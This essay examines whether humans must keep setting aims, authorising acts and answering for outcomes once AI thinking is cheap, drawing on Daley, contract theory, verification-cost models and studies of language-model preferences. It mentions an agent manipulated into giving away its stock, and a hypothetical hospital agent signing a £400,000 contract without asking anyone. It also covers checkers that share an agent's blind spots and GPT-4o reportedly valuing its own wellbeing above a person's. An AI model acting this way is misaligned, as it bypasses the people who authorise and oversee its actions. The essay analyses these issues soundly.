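# Human responsibility and authorisation when machine thinking is abundant

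## The claim that responsibility outlasts cheap thinking

Organisations act through people. A board sets a company's aims, an authorised manager signs a contract, and if the contract turns out badly, somebody has to explain it, pay for it or lose a job over it. Usually the same people have also done the thinking behind these acts, so there was little reason to separate the thinking from the rest of their work. The distinction matters now because artificial intelligence (AI) software compares suppliers, negotiates terms and, in some companies, places the order. Lawyers, philosophers and managers disagree about whether people must go on choosing the aims, giving the approval and taking the blame, or whether machines could take that over too.

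### Daley's thought experiment

Mark Daley expects people to keep the rest of the job. Reletter's *Noetic engines*, a directory entry for Daley's newsletter, lists Daley as Chief AI Officer at Western University in Canada. Daley makes the case in an undated essay, *When everything becomes less hard*. It came out between 9 October 2025, the date of the newest post listed in the directory entry before the essay was added, and the end of March 2026, when it was already online. Daley was replying to an older essay on the miseries of big organisations, which was the pick of the week in Leadership in Tech's *Why is everything so hard in a large organization?* (2021), a newsletter issue named after that essay.

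The older essay, as Daley retells it, blames the structure of large organisations more than the people in them. Incentives conflict, coordination takes a lot of effort, and each person does best by protecting their own position, even when everyone ends up worse off. Daley then removes the scarcity behind much of this by supposing that superintelligent AI is everywhere and cheap, and does all intellectual work better than people do, from strategy and legal analysis to negotiation and persuasion. This is a strong form of cognitive abundance, the condition in which machines do most intellectual work at least as well as people, at very low cost.

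Daley expects organisations to survive abundant machine thinking as more than some servers and a procurement account, because they are also "engines for wanting, for authorising, and for being held responsible". Wanting here means setting the goals an organisation pursues, as distinct from working out how to achieve them. To authorise an act is to make it count as the act of the principal, the person or body on whose behalf it is done, so that it binds the principal. To be held responsible is to have to explain an act, repair its harm or bear a penalty for it.

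Daley expects meetings that exist to pass on information to die out. The cost of dealing with outsiders would fall so far that, by Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist, big hierarchies would lose much of their purpose. Ownership would change less, because factories, licences and brands stay valuable however common intelligence becomes. Daley therefore forecasts, among other forms of organisation, a "thin-shell megacorp", a large holder of assets in which a few board members, signatories and public representatives sit above AI systems that plan, negotiate, audit and execute. Fewer people would each carry more responsibility, amid systems that "can do everything except be morally blamed". Another form is a loose network of small legal entities that contract with one another at machine speed.

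Daley argues that a few people are still needed to sign contracts, accept liability (the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm), face the regulator, settle conflicts of value, and be the people a community can hold to account. Daley also expects meetings to survive where their purpose is legitimacy, which means that people have reason to accept a decision as rightly made even when they disagree with it. The essay is a thought experiment and supports these claims with reasoning, not data.

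### The argument in four premises

Daley does not lay the reasoning out formally. Rebuilt as an argument, it needs something like this:

1. Organisations want things, authorise acts and are held responsible, as well as think.
2. Wanting, authorising and being held responsible are not kinds of thinking.
3. AI supplies only thinking.
4. Only humans can perform these three functions.

Therefore humans must go on performing them, however good and cheap machine thinking becomes.

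Premise 1 is hard to quarrel with. A company adopts targets, enters contracts and gets sued.

Premise 2 is most convincing for authorising. However good the legal analysis of a contract, it binds nobody until someone with the power to sign does so. The case for wanting is less clear, because choosing between a cheaper service and a safer one takes a lot of thought, and a machine that thinks better than people about everything would presumably think better about that too. Daley replies that some conflicts of value do not reduce to optimisation, at least not "without smuggling the moral conclusions into the objective function", the target that a system's designers give it to maximise. On this view, somebody has already chosen before the machine starts calculating. Daley may be right, but mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it.

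Being held responsible depends only partly on thinking. Paying compensation requires little intellect, but explaining a decision is at least partly an intellectual task. Daley expects machines to do it very well, logging the evidence, predicted consequences and alternatives for every decision. So if responsibility includes owing others an explanation, abundant machine thinking makes that part easier. Other people must still judge the explanation and impose consequences on someone.

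Premise 3 is hard to reconcile with Daley's supposition, which is about *agentic* AI, meaning systems that act. In the network of small entities, artificial agents conclude agreements on behalf of human owners, which is acting as well as thinking. An agent may only be passing along authority that a human gave it, as a clerk might, but this needs an argument, and describing AI as a supply of thought does not provide one.

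The argument depends most on premise 4. Without it, the argument shows that the functions survive and that thinking alone does not discharge them, but leaves open who or what performs them. Daley's own wording is weaker than the premise. The essay calls humans "the only entities our legal and moral systems currently recognise as answerable". The word "currently" makes this a claim about today's institutions rather than about what machines can be. Even that claim is slightly inaccurate, since the law already lets companies answer in their own name. With the weaker wording, the argument shows only that humans keep these functions until law and morality recognise something else. Daley's remark about systems that nobody can morally blame suggests the stronger claim, but the essay doesn't give the argument that the strong conclusion needs.

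### An older version, on a slide

The same thought has circulated for years as a photograph of a typed page that reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". People usually credit the page to IBM and date it to 1979.

The evidence for that origin is thin, because the date and the source come from one person's account. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The person who posted it said that it came from internal IBM training in 1979, and later that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. Jonty Wareing asked the IBM Corporate Archives about it, and a member of staff searched the collection several times without finding it. The failed search is only weak evidence against the slide, because branch offices apparently often produced material that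 nobody archived.

Later citations sound more confident but add no evidence. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without giving a reference. *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a client note from the law firm Baker Botts, also mentions a training manual, and its footnote leads back to Willison's post. The economist Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, more cautiously calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down". It is safest to treat the slogan as folklore that is probably genuine.

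The slide's conclusion that a computer must not make decisions, because it cannot be held accountable, follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations routinely separate the two, as when ministers answer for officials or employers pay for the mistakes of their staff. If a person who hands a decision to a computer stays accountable for the result, the computer's lack of accountability does not by itself rule out letting it decide.

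California has more or less legislated on that basis. Its Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such defendants can no longer argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of fault, so they are not automatically liable. The provision does not stop computers from making decisions. As Baker Botts observe, it turns the slide's principle around by holding the people and companies behind a computer accountable because the computer cannot be.

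### What "must" could mean

The word "must" appears both on the slide and in the conclusion of Daley's argument as rebuilt above. It can express at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

If the claim is conceptual, it means that a machine could not authorise or answer for anything, whatever the law said, because nothing it did would count as authorising or answering. In the same way, nobody can inherit from a person who is still alive. The claim would not weaken as machines improve, but a single coherent example of a machine authorising or answering for something would refute it.

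The legal claim is that current rules require a human, or someone other than the machine, to be responsible. We can check this claim by reading the rules, and a legislature can make it false by changing them. Assembly Bill 316 gives the claim limited support, since it covers only who is responsible in civil suits in one state.

A moral "must" means that handing the function to a machine would be wrong even where the law permits it and the machine does the job well. For instance, someone might think that a person facing dismissal is owed another person's judgement. Neither better machines nor a change in the law would obviously undermine that view.

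The practical claim is that arrangements without a human work worse. A practitioner quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a paper on how companies can keep track of AI agents, says of software that changes machinery settings that "there has to be a human validation". The worry is that the software could do damage nobody can undo. That is sensible, but whether it justifies a human check depends on how often the software errs and whether a human would catch the error. Under cognitive abundance, with machines better than the people checking them, human checks could make results worse.

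Daley's phrase "currently recognise" supports the legal reading, and it supports the moral reading only as a description of people's current moral habits. The phrase about systems that nobody can blame is a conceptual claim, if it is a claim at all. Readers who miss the difference between the two phrases will think the essay has established more than it has.

### A human, or an organisation?

Answers to "who is responsible?" can slip in a similar way between a person and an organisation, such as "the head of purchasing" and "the company". A company can pay a sum that would ruin any of its staff, and can still pay after they have all left, but nobody can send it to prison. A person can be ashamed, face the victim and explain, and lose a career, but may have had no control over what happened. After a Tesla in self-driving mode killed a motorcyclist in April 2024, police arrested the driver,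 who admitted to looking at a phone. Bonderud asks whether the manufacturer, the regulator or the software's creators should share the blame.

Writers on AI in business often give both answers together. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, comes close to Daley's position. It allows agents to execute tasks but keeps accountability with "human roles and organizational units". It lists eight things that should stay with humans, including goal-setting, approval and liability, which match Daley's three functions nearly one for one. But in its examples, the finance department is responsible for the payment and quality management for the corrective action. If machines take over a department's work, the department can remain accountable under this rule without any particular person having to answer for what happens.

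Each answer has problems when it stands alone. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". *The Integrator Advantage* warns of the opposite problem, in which employees serve as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) tries to combine the two answers. It proposes a special kind of company, the "A-corp", to stand for a collection of AI agents, so that a victim could identify the company and then trace it to a responsible human. Under Assembly Bill 316, responsibility can stop with the company, since a company can be a defendant just as a person can.

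The difference matters for premise 4. If it is enough for an organisation to be answerable, then "only humans" is too strong, at least for compensation. Otherwise, anyone defending the premise has to explain what a human adds that a solvent company lacks.

### Agents, and a hospital's pumps

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a browser or a payment account, with little or no human approval of each step. By contrast, the output of chatbots a few years ago did nothing until a person acted on it. By late 2026, agents were doing ordinary commercial work. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reported in November that companies can give an agent a budget and rules and let it choose and buy software in the online store of Amazon's cloud business. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans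 Can’t* (2026) reports that agents also negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, leaving companies to work out how much authority the software should have. Agents can be easy to fool. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a shopkeeping agent to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) finds that responsibility is harder to assign for agents than for traditional software because agents cost little to create and work across the boundaries between organisations.

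Suppose a hospital tells its purchasing agent to cut costs. Without asking anyone, the agent signs a three-year, £400,000 contract for a cheaper make of infusion pump, a device that feeds fluids and drugs into a patient at a set rate. The pumps fail, and a patient is harmed. Buying medical equipment is a step beyond the software purchases that Shao describes, but not a large one for an agent that already negotiates with suppliers.

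The hospital wanted to spend less, but it never said how much reliability it would give up for the saving. The agent decided that when it chose the pump, whether or not "wanting" is the right word for what the agent did.

No human approved the contract, but somebody connected the agent to the hospital's purchasing system and left it able to sign. The supplier will say that this was enough to authorise the contract. If the supplier is right, the hospital is bound by a purchase that nobody there decided to make.

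The hardest of the three questions is who answers for the choice. The hospital can pay, and the agent can produce a flawless log of its reasons. But the manager who wrote the instruction to cut costs never saw the contract, and the agent's developer never heard of the pumps. The patient might receive the money and the log and still want to know which person thought it was all right for the software to choose the pumps on its own.

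## Whether responsibility becomes the scarce resource

The hospital could have a buyer read each contract before the agent signs it, but the agent was meant to save the cost of the buyer's time. If every organisation faces this trade-off, abundant machine thinking might make responsibility the scarce part of the work, which people are still paid to do. This is a practical version of Daley's claim, and it could be true even if a machine could in principle be responsible for what it does.

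### Firms, markets and the gaps in contracts

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when prices are supposed to direct production. Prices mostly don't direct work inside a firm, where a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager ordered it. Coase's explanation was that using markets is costly, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Because the contract states only the limits, it suits an employer who doesn't yet know what work will need doing.

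AI agents make markets cheaper to use, because an agent can ask two hundred suppliers for a price overnight and haggle with all of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a theoretical paper on artificial general intelligence, cites an argument that cheaper searching, communicating and contracting are the fundamental economic promise of agents. If nothing else changed, firms would shrink, as Daley expects. But the same software also makes a large firm cheaper to run internally, and in Coase's theory the size of firms depends on which of the two costs is lower. The theory is therefore compatible with both Daley's loose network of small entities and the thin-shell megacorp.

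Cheaper contracts are still incomplete. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes work he began with Sanford Grossman in 1983 and continued with John Moore. Real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things, so someone must have the right to decide about whatever is missing. Grossman and Hart called this the residual control right, and concluded that owning an asset means holding this right over it.

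Hart's example is a power plant next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for coal, which cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later, they discover that ash matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may well allow the mine to supply it. The mine can then charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else would be very expensive. If the plant's owner had bought the mine beforehand, the owner could have ordered the cleaner coal and fired a manager who refused. But buying the mine also gives its manager less reason to think of better ways of mining, because the manager needs the owner's permission to try them and might have to give up part of the gain.

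A superintelligent lawyer would probably have thought of ash, and abundant machine thinking should close many contractual gaps like this one. Other gaps have different causes. Both sides may understand that the plant should install a boiler suited to this mine's coal, yet be unable to write an enforceable contract that requires it. Coase also noticed that a buyer signing a long contract often can't yet say which of several services they will want, and better foresight helps less when the buyer hasn't decided.

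Economists have not all accepted the theory. According to VoxEU, nearly all of Hart's own recent work ignores it, because of a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. The full theory sets out to explain which firm should own which assets, though, and the argument here needs much less: if a contract leaves a matter open, somebody must have the right to settle it. That somebody may be a company. The company may also let an agent make the daily decisions and keep only the right to overrule it. Residual control rights therefore give a reason to expect that owners will persist, but not that a person will do the deciding. (Nor do they show who inside a company would hold the power, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, two economists, expect AI to pull towards the centre.)

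### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues locate the scarcity in the time of people who can tell whether a machine has done its work well. In their model, all the tasks in the economy stand in a line from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

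"Computing power" here includes the knowledge that machines can draw on. As it grows, every task gets cheaper to automate. The cost to verify depends on people and on how long mistakes take to appear, which can be milliseconds for a programming error but may be years for a bad investment. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out.

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the human wage. It checks the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay to check that task. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks cheap enough to automate minus the share cheap enough to verify. They call the share that meets both conditions the verifiable share.

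Suppose a hospital's purchasing department has ten tasks. A person costs £40 a task, and the hospital will pay up to £25 to have a task checked. The figures are invented.

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to deliveries | £1 | £2 | Machine does it, person checks |
| Compare list prices | £1 | £3 | Machine does it, person checks |
| Draft a purchase order | £2 | £5 | Machine does it, person checks |
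| Look up a supplier's licence | £3 | £8 | Machine does it, person checks |
| Forecast demand in five years | £5 | £500 | Machine does it, nobody checks |
| Choose a make of pump | £6 | £300 | Machine does it, nobody checks |
| Judge whether a supplier will stay solvent | £8 | £200 | Machine does it, nobody checks |
| Unpack and inspect a delivery | £90 | £10 | Person does it |
| Fit a replacement part | £120 | £15 | Person does it |
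| Win over doctors who distrust a supplier | £200 | £400 | Person does it |

Of ten tasks, machines are cheaper at seven and people can affordably check six, so the measurability gap is one task in ten. But machines don't yet do two of the six checkable tasks, so people check only four of the seven tasks that machines do, and three go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say that the risk comes from the unchecked tasks, not from the gap as such.

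If computing becomes so cheap that machines undercut people on all ten tasks, checking still costs the same. People can still check six tasks, so four go unchecked, and the gap also grows to four. If the staff then lose half their experience, every cost of checking doubles. Checking a fitted part then costs £30, which is over budget, and five of the ten tasks go unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues think experience will decline. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates junior work stops training its future checkers. Experts who correct a machine also produce the data used to train it to work without them. Hiring better experts may not help much, since their pay can rise faster than their checking speed.

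None of these costs is estimated from data, so the model shows how checking could become the bottleneck, not that it has. The formula for verification is also odd because it multiplies the expert's wage by the whole delay, as if the expert spent all that time checking. Catalini and colleagues defend this on the ground that whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. But then their cost to verify combines the cost of inspecting the work with the separate cost of being responsible for it.

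### Why unchecked work can pay

A hospital might let an agent choose pumps unchecked because it keeps the saving while much of the harm falls on other people. In the example, the agent saves £34 a choice. Suppose one choice in a thousand does £100,000 of damage that a human buyer would have avoided. The expected harm is then £100 a choice. If the hospital pays for a fifth of the damage, it loses £20 a choice on average and comes out £14 ahead, while the hospital and its patients together are £66 worse off. A hospital that had to pay for all the damage would keep the human buyer.

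Catalini and colleagues call this harm to outsiders a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks fine when it arrives. One of their examples is a program that passes every test but contains a hidden security hole. They calculate the harm as the volume of agents' work, times the share nobody has verified, times the degree to which the agents have drifted from what people wanted. Under this formula, unchecked work would be harmless if agents reliably did what people wanted, so the scarcity of checkers matters only to the extent that agents go wrong.

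Firms also check too little because some of the benefit goes to others. A firm that works out how to test a purchasing agent creates tools and precedents that its competitors can use. Catalini and colleagues therefore want strict liability or compulsory insurance, so that firms bear the losses they cause and are willing to spend more on checking. With a budget of £250 instead of £25, the hospital could afford to check whether its suppliers will stay solvent.

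Once failure has a price, Catalini and colleagues expect value to move to whoever underwrites the outcome by promising to pay if it goes wrong. Everyone can buy the automation, so a software company would compete by selling a guaranteed result. It would need enough capital to pay for failures, and good enough records of past outcomes to check new work cheaply. The best experts might gather in a few dominant "underwriters of record". This part of the argument is an informal sketch, but it's plausible that customers would pay for a guarantee they can't provide themselves.

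This prediction supports Daley less than it may seem to. The underwriters are companies with large balance sheets. They would employ human experts, at least for a while, but customers would pay for the company's ability to cover a loss. So responsibility could become very valuable without any individual having more of it.

### Ten thousand decisions a day

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a similar mismatch inside institutions. AI can produce one more decision at almost no cost, but each disputed diagnosis or refused benefit may need somebody's attention. The accountability lag is the widening gap between how fast AI expands an institution's activity and how fast the institution's ability to govern that activity grows. Institutions tend to respond by formally keeping a human reviewer, even as the reviewer loses the chance to examine anything properly.

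The proposed measure is accountability elasticity, or how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its operations grow. If the number of decisions doubles and this capacity grows by 10%, the elasticity is about 0.1. An elasticity of 1 means both grow at the same rate. Stanford Law School offers no measured values. It suggests imagining that use increased a hundredfold and asking who would review the extra decisions, stop the system and answer to the people affected.

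Suppose that an organisation's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours a day, which would require 125 people working eight-hour days. Few organisations would buy agents if they needed that many reviewers. Reviewing a random 1% would take ten hours, two more than one person's working day.

The sample shows roughly how well the system works. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, after twenty working days the reviewer has seen 2,000 decisions and about 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The sample doesn't need to grow with the business, because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many decisions the reviewer checks. At a million decisions a day, full review would take 12,500 people, while the daily sample could stay at a hundred decisions.

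Checking a sample does much less for the people affected by the decisions. With 10,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 1%, the agents make about 100 mistakes a day. On average, the sample contains one of them, and the other 99 go ahead. An acceptable error rate doesn't help someone whose treatment the system wrongly refused. That person needs a way to complain, and the organisation needs people to deal with complaints. If one decision in a hundred leads to a complaint, and each complaint takes an hour to answer, that is another 100 hours of work a day, or twelve to thirteen staff.

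Handling complaints, unlike sampling, takes more work as the number of decisions grows, unless errors become rarer. A single elasticity figure hides this difference, because a value near zero is fine for sampling but would be terrible for complaints.

An organisation can review more decisions by spending less time on each. Stanford Law School cites a system at the health insurer Cigna that reportedly let company doctors refuse claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one doctor gets through 10,000 claims in three hours and twenty minutes. The patients got a vaguely worded letter and had to appeal, so they did much of the work of finding the mistakes.

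### If machines do the checking too

All of this assumes that the reviewers are people. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which that assumption fails. In the model, some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, and computing power grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that growth cannot continue unless the amount of it increases or its value rises without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed.

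The economy ends up automating every bottleneck. If one were left to people, the rest of the economy would grow and the bottleneck's value would rise until automating it was worth the cost, however high. People may keep some of the supplementary work. They also still earn wages, because employing them saves computing power that has other uses. But no wage can exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, so labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. For instance, if replacing all human work would take 10 units of computing power and the economy has 90, workers get at most 10% of income. When it has 990, they get at most 1%. Restrepo concludes that if half of us stopped working in such an economy, "we would not be missed".

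Restrepo does not discuss responsibility, but suggests that decision making may be a bottleneck and judicial work may be supplementary. If so, machines would take over most decision making, while judges might keep their jobs because growth would not depend on their work. Most people who care about courts would find that a strange reason to keep human judges.

One could argue for a different result on the grounds that no amount of computing power can replace a person in answering for an outcome. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar argument about physical work, and finds that human labour persists even with unlimited computing if one essential physical task is infinitely expensive to automate. Answering for outcomes could play the same role in the model, but only if it were essential to growth as well as exclusively human. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on Restrepo's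 paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that sport loses its value if humans don't do it, but that growth could continue anyway as long as machines can do enough of the other work.

Answering for decisions may be no different from sport in this respect. Every contract needs a party that the other side can sue, but one company can be a party to a million contracts, so output could grow a great deal before the economy needed more such parties. Complaints grow with the number of decisions, so answering them in person is closer to a bottleneck, but an economy can grow while treating complainants badly.

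Catalini and colleagues reply to Restrepo that humans will still be needed, because verification is the bottleneck. But verification is also work, so if machines can do all work, as Restrepo assumes, they can do verification too. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI can verify the work of other AI systems.

Catalini and colleagues think that machine checking mostly produces false confidence. It gets cheaper with computing power, so firms will use it, but a checker with the same design and training as the agent is likely to make the same mistakes. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions in the earlier example are wrong, an independent checker that misses a tenth of the errors lets 10 through. A checker that shares the agent's weaknesses might miss nine tenths and let 90 through. It would report only 10 errors, so managers would believe that the agent is wrong once in a thousand decisions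 rather than once in a hundred.

This is a real danger, but Catalini and colleagues assume its size instead of measuring it. Whenever AI does the checking, they multiply the drift by a penalty much greater than one. The penalty presumably depends on how similar the checker is to the system it checks. A firm can buy the checker from a different developer, and can plant errors to see how many it catches. Human reviewers miss errors too, so AI checking should be compared with the checks that people actually carry out.

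Catalini and colleagues also accept that some work is much easier to check than to do, including mathematical proofs and protein folding. Whenever people find a way to measure whether a result is right, such as an automated test for software, Catalini and colleagues reclassify the check from verification to execution. Human verification is then whatever machines can't yet check, so it is nearly true by definition that humans have to do it. The important question is how much of it there will be. They expect machines to keep taking over tasks that now need expert judgement. If machines think better than people about everything, there could be very little left.

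### Checking and answering

Suppose checking becomes cheap and reliable, and several independent systems check a hospital's choice of pumps for a few pence before it buys them. One day the pumps fail anyway, and a patient wants an explanation and compensation. The checking systems may have more information about the pumps than anybody at the hospital, but that does not make them answerable. An outside engineer may also know more about a pump than the hospital's chief executive does, and the patient will still turn to the hospital.

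Abundant machine thinking supplies plenty of the knowledge and time needed to check work, but it does not create more standing to answer for it. That standing is a position that other people recognise, and it comes from law and from relationships, such as the one between a hospital and its patients.

Responsibility need not become scarce, because good checking makes it cheaper to answer for outcomes, at least in money. If one pump choice in a thousand goes wrong and costs £100,000, a promise to cover the loss costs an average of £100 per choice. If cheap checking reduces failures to one in a hundred thousand, the same promise costs £1. The big profits that Catalini and colleagues foresee for underwriters seem most likely while failures are common or hard to predict. Later, other companies with enough capital could offer the same guarantee, and competition would push the price down towards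 the expected loss. The exception is rare disasters that could ruin the guarantor, for which capital might stay scarce however good the checking is.

The economic argument gives good reason to think organisations will still need someone to answer for what their agents do, but much weaker reason to think this will be valuable human work. The most promising candidate for such work is the hour a staff member spends explaining the pump to the patient, because cheaper computing doesn't shorten it. But a machine could also explain the pump, perhaps better. The hour is scarce only if the patient is owed an explanation from a person, and these models don't cover whether that is so.

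## Wanting: who sets the ends

What the hospital wants partly determines whether the patient gets that hour with a member of staff. If it only wants to balance its budget, a machine can do the explaining. Of Daley's three functions, wanting, or setting the ends, looks the easiest to reserve for people, but only on the assumption that someone can finish choosing the end before anyone starts on the means. On that assumption, the board decides what the hospital is for, and machines work out how to achieve it.

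### What "cut costs" leaves open

Before anyone can act on the instruction "cut costs", somebody has to decide which costs count, over how many years, and what the hospital will give up for the saving. Suppose the old make of pump would cost £460,000 over three years and fail twice, while the cheaper make would cost £400,000 and fail five times. The cheaper make saves £20,000 for each extra failure. The instruction doesn't specify whether avoiding a failure is worth that much, so the agent decides this when it chooses which make to buy, even if it never does the calculation.

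More careful wording is only a partial fix. "Cut costs without reducing safety" would rule out the cheaper pumps, but it would also rule out a change that saved a million pounds and added a tiny risk the board would happily accept. The philosopher David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that a lot of practical thinking involves working out what the end is, as well as how to reach it. Someone who wants a good holiday, for example, has to work out what would count as one before looking for a way to get it.

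Some choices are only about means, such as which font the agent uses on the order form. A rough test is whether the people who gave the instruction would care which option the agent chose, if they knew about the choice and both options achieved the stated goal. The board wouldn't care about the font, but it would care about the pump, so the agent chose part of the hospital's end when it chose the pump.

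*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a chapter for a handbook from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), compares specifying an AI system's goals to writing an incomplete contract, the problem that Hart studied. One difference is that the owner of the asset decides what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation, whereas an AI agent usually just carries on when its instructions don't cover one.

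It can be hard to find out what the agent has decided. Software that diagnoses illness, for example, has to trade missed cases against false alarms. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the software should diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness is above 10%, because at 10% the chance of a miss, multiplied by nine, equals the 90% chance of a false alarm. If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. A patient with a 15% chance of being ill is diagnosed under the first weighting and goes home under the second, although the medical facts are the same.

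Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, worked out such weightings for language models, the software on which most AI agents run. For each patient, they asked a model how likely the illness was and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated the weightings that best explained the model's decisions. Across four model set-ups, these matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, while the weightings that the models reported when asked matched 24% to 58%. The calculated weightings had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions, but for one set-up the difference was 58 percentage points, which is too large for the fitting to explain away.

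Telling the models which weighting to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and in a minority of cases it moved them the wrong way. So a model only approximates the weighting a hospital specifies, and uses its own if the hospital doesn't specify one.

In *When everything becomes less hard*, Daley argues that "specification becomes destiny" and that the contest moves to who sets the rules, who can change them and who has a veto. But writing the specification is intellectual work, so if people are to set the ends, they must also do some of the thinking.

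### Aims that no member holds

It can also be unclear what the board wants. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. To be one, it needs aims, beliefs about the world, and a way of acting on them that is reasonably consistent over time. Its aims can differ from those of every member.

Suppose three directors agree that the hospital should make cost-cutting its main aim if and only if three things are true: the deficit threatens the hospital's survival, savings would not harm patients, and the government will let the hospital keep what it saves.

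| | Deficit threatens survival | Savings would not harm patients | Hospital keeps the savings | Make cost-cutting the main aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes the aim, but a two-to-one majority accepts each of the reasons that together require it. This is a version of the discursive dilemma. If the directors vote on the aim, the hospital rejects it while officially accepting every reason for it. If they instead vote on the reasons and follow the result, the hospital adopts an aim that none of them wants.

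Following the reasons can make sense because boards often settle such questions months apart, and staff and regulators rely on the earlier answers, so the board is already committed by the time the aim comes up. A cleverer voting rule would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee consistent results if it treats members equally and settles every question in the same way, based only on the members' views on that question. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes overrule its majority.

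So it isn't enough to object to a machine-made aim on the grounds that no human holds it, since committees produce such aims already. The hospital's aim does still come from human judgements, three about each reason. But if an AI system took Cole's seat and voted the same way, the hospital would end up with the same aim. (Whether group agency is also a model for holding an AI system responsible is a separate matter.)

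### Whether AI systems want anything

An AI system on the board would contribute something of its own only if it had preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then made each model choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders in case the order affected the answer.

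The researchers gave each outcome a score that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If the averages are one point apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of scores predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are consistent.

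The scores predicted choices better for larger models. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sets of three options, whereas random choices would produce such cycles in 25%. When the largest models answered open questions, they picked the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

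Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of lives. When they gave GPT-4o a scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed the midpoint, it again ranked the lives unequally. This makes the ranking much weaker evidence of a settled value, though it doesn't show that the model is indifferent, since people also profess neutrality and then lean one way when they have to choose. The forced choice may be the more relevant test for an agent, because a purchasing agent eventually has to pick a supplier.

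Later work suggests that the models' preferences are less consistent than they first appeared. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should like an improved version of that outcome at least as much. GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in only 41% of comparisons, or 59% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini managed 74% with reasoning, so consistency did not consistently increase with size. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models chose coherently between risks and returns, but that an option's position on the list also affected their choices.

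A model may rank outcomes consistently without acting on that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told the models that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. The high-ranked outcome didn't reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas simply urging the models to do well reliably improved it in 25.

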